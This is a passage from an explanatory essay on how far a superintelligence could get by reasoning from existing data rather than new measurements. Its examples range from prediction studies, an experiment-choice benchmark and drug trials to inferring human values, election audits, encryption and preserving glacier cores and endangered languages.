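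Larger datasets can improve predictions. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained an AI on Danish records of people's jobs, income and health. By the researchers' measure, it predicted who would die within four years about 11 per cent better than earlier methods. In other cases, extra data have added nothing. American courts used a program that could draw on 137 facts about each defendant to estimate whether they would reoffend. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that it did no better than a formula using only age and number of previous convictions.

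Some apparent successes have been mistakes. Kapoor told the Carnegie Endowment that he and Narayanan had found major errors in studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. In several, information about the answers had leaked into the training data. With the errors corrected, the complex models did no better than a standard, decades-old statistical method.

These results are evidence against the idea that a superintelligence could work out someone's future from an ordinary file about them. They don't limit what an agent could predict if it can gather new data. An agent that could ask the family a question every month, for example, would have a much easier task.

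### Choosing better experiments

An agent that can choose what to measure may learn much more from the same number of measurements. Suppose one of 1,024 components in a machine is faulty, and each test shows whether a chosen group contains the fault. Testing components one at a time takes about 512 tests on average, while testing half of the remaining components each time takes ten. If every component is equally likely to be faulty, no agent can average fewer than ten tests, because finding the fault requires ten bits of information and each test gives at most one.

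*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight new problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. Each AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same for every participant, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same rules and had no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Everyone had 40 hours of computing on one processor. The best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

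The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert, typically needing about 17 hours of computing to match what the expert achieved in 40. This estimate is rough because it rests on only eight problems, and the true figure could plausibly be from 1.15 to 4.4. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts.

So intelligence can make scarce experimental time go further. If the same ratio applied to the earlier example of 1,000 week-long experiments, each dependent on the one before, the project would take about eight years instead of 19. The ratio might not apply, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and results that were easy to check. They also assigned the problems, so the test doesn't measure how well an AI chooses what to study.

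The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the faster trend continued for another two years, an AI would need about four minutes of computing to match the expert's 40 hours. A single useful experiment can easily take longer than that, so the trend would probably slow unless the AI could predict most results without running the experiments. The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 15 months, with no acceleration.

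Forecasts of very fast AI progress are sensitive to assumptions about skill at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a later forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*. The estimated chance that better choice of experiments alone would make AI progress faster and faster rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median forecast for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this use of their trend naive because it assumes that the trend continues and that their eight problems represent research at leading AI companies.

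### Medicine by reasoning alone

Even a superintelligence may be unable to work out some cures from what biologists already know, though some people hope it could. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) argues that a drug's effect depends on how the whole body responds over time, which may be impossible to work out even from exact knowledge of the molecules. This argument rests on a pattern in past experience rather than a theorem, and some diseases may have a simple cause that a superintelligence could find in existing data. The essay also reports that only about 600 of some 11,000 known human diseases have an approved treatment, and it attributes much of the gap to ordinary unfinished science.

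Testing for rare side effects shows how reasoning can reduce the need for data without removing it. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. Suppose an AI infers that the drug harms only carriers of a gene variant found in one person in 100. The drug would then harm one carrier in 100, so a trial of about 300 carriers would have the same chance of seeing a case. (Doctors already test for a gene variant before prescribing the HIV drug abacavir.) The AI's inference would cut the number of trial patients a hundredfold, but researchers would still have to test it.

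Waiting can be harder to avoid. To learn whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years, researchers have to wait ten years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome. They would need evidence that the sign is reliable, though old medical records may contain that evidence.

AI could also save time by choosing better drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. If AI raised the success rate to one in two, companies would need to test two drugs for each approval instead of ten. Amodei's forecast depends on gains of this kind, along with faster laboratory work and better measurement, but it doesn't require an AI that can skip every trial.

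### Reading humanity's values from its records

A superintelligence that read everything people have written could learn a lot about what people say they want, since today's models already predict many survey answers. Some hope it could also learn what humanity values this way, but the records leave out most people in the past, who wrote nothing.

Even complete records of a person's behaviour would not be enough to determine what that person wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and mistakes. A chess player who loses may have played badly while trying to win, or may have lost on purpose. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are as simple as the sensible one. An AI has to add assumptions about people, such as that they usually want to win games and avoid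 pain. Those assumptions may be easy to find in human writing, but someone has to decide to rely on them.

The last obstacle would remain even if the AI knew everyone's wishes exactly. Suppose three friends are choosing a holiday. Ana ranks the options beach, mountains, city; Ben ranks them mountains, city, beach; and Cleo ranks them city, beach, mountains. Two of the three prefer the beach to the mountains, two prefer the mountains to the city, and two prefer the city to the beach. No option beats both of the others by majority vote, and learning more about these rankings would not change that. *The Structure of Opacity* concludes that an AI cannot derive a single answer from conflicting values unless people supply a procedure for settling the conflict. An AI could still suggest procedures, explain their consequences and find compromises that people had missed.

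### Why new measurements gain value

As analysis becomes cheap, forecasts are limited more by the available data. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecasting service whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. For $8, the service took five minutes, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7 per cent. A rival AI gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10. When capable forecasters who have read much the same material agree this closely, paying for a fourth opinion is unlikely to help much. New data, such as results from a trial of a new nasal spray, could change the estimate far more.

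For the same reason, automated laboratories, weather sensors and regular tests of sewage for viruses become more valuable. So do old archives, because an AI can read millions of pages that historians never had time for. Raw data are worth keeping even after a summary is published, because the summary, like the clerk's slip, may leave out what a later analyst needs.

### Which secrets stay safe

Random checks work against election fraud, as they do against smuggling, because nobody can predict what will be checked. In Colorado, election officials record how machines counted the ballots, then roll 20 ten-sided dice in public to choose which ballots to check by hand. The dice produce about 66 bits that nobody could have known during the machine count. Officials who need stronger guarantees can use certified quantum randomness.

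One-time pads also stay safe, but the key must be as long as the message. A one-terabyte drive of random bits would encrypt about four years of continuous speech in one direction at ordinary telephone quality. Someone has to deliver a copy of the drive by hand and guard both copies, and the pad doesn't protect against a microphone in the room.

Secrets that rely on a hard mathematical problem are less certain to stay secret, especially after the recent results on lattices. The risk is greatest for information that must stay private for decades, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them if a better method appears. Changing the encryption later does not protect the stored copies. Deleting a file protects its contents only if no other copy exists and nobody can infer them from something else.

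### Records to make now

Some evidence will soon be impossible to collect. When a mountain glacier melts, the layers of ice that held a year-by-year sample of past air and dust mix and drain away. The Ice Memory project drills cores from threatened glaciers to store in Antarctica, so that scientists can study them with instruments that don't yet exist. A superintelligence could learn far more from such a core than we can, but it could not get the same information from the meltwater.

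Nobody can save everything, so the best things to save are those that are disappearing and have no substitute. A language with three elderly speakers may survive only in their memories, whereas many libraries already hold copies of a common newspaper. Even a poor recording of the speakers talking is worth making, because later software may clean up the sound and work out grammar that the person recording did not notice.
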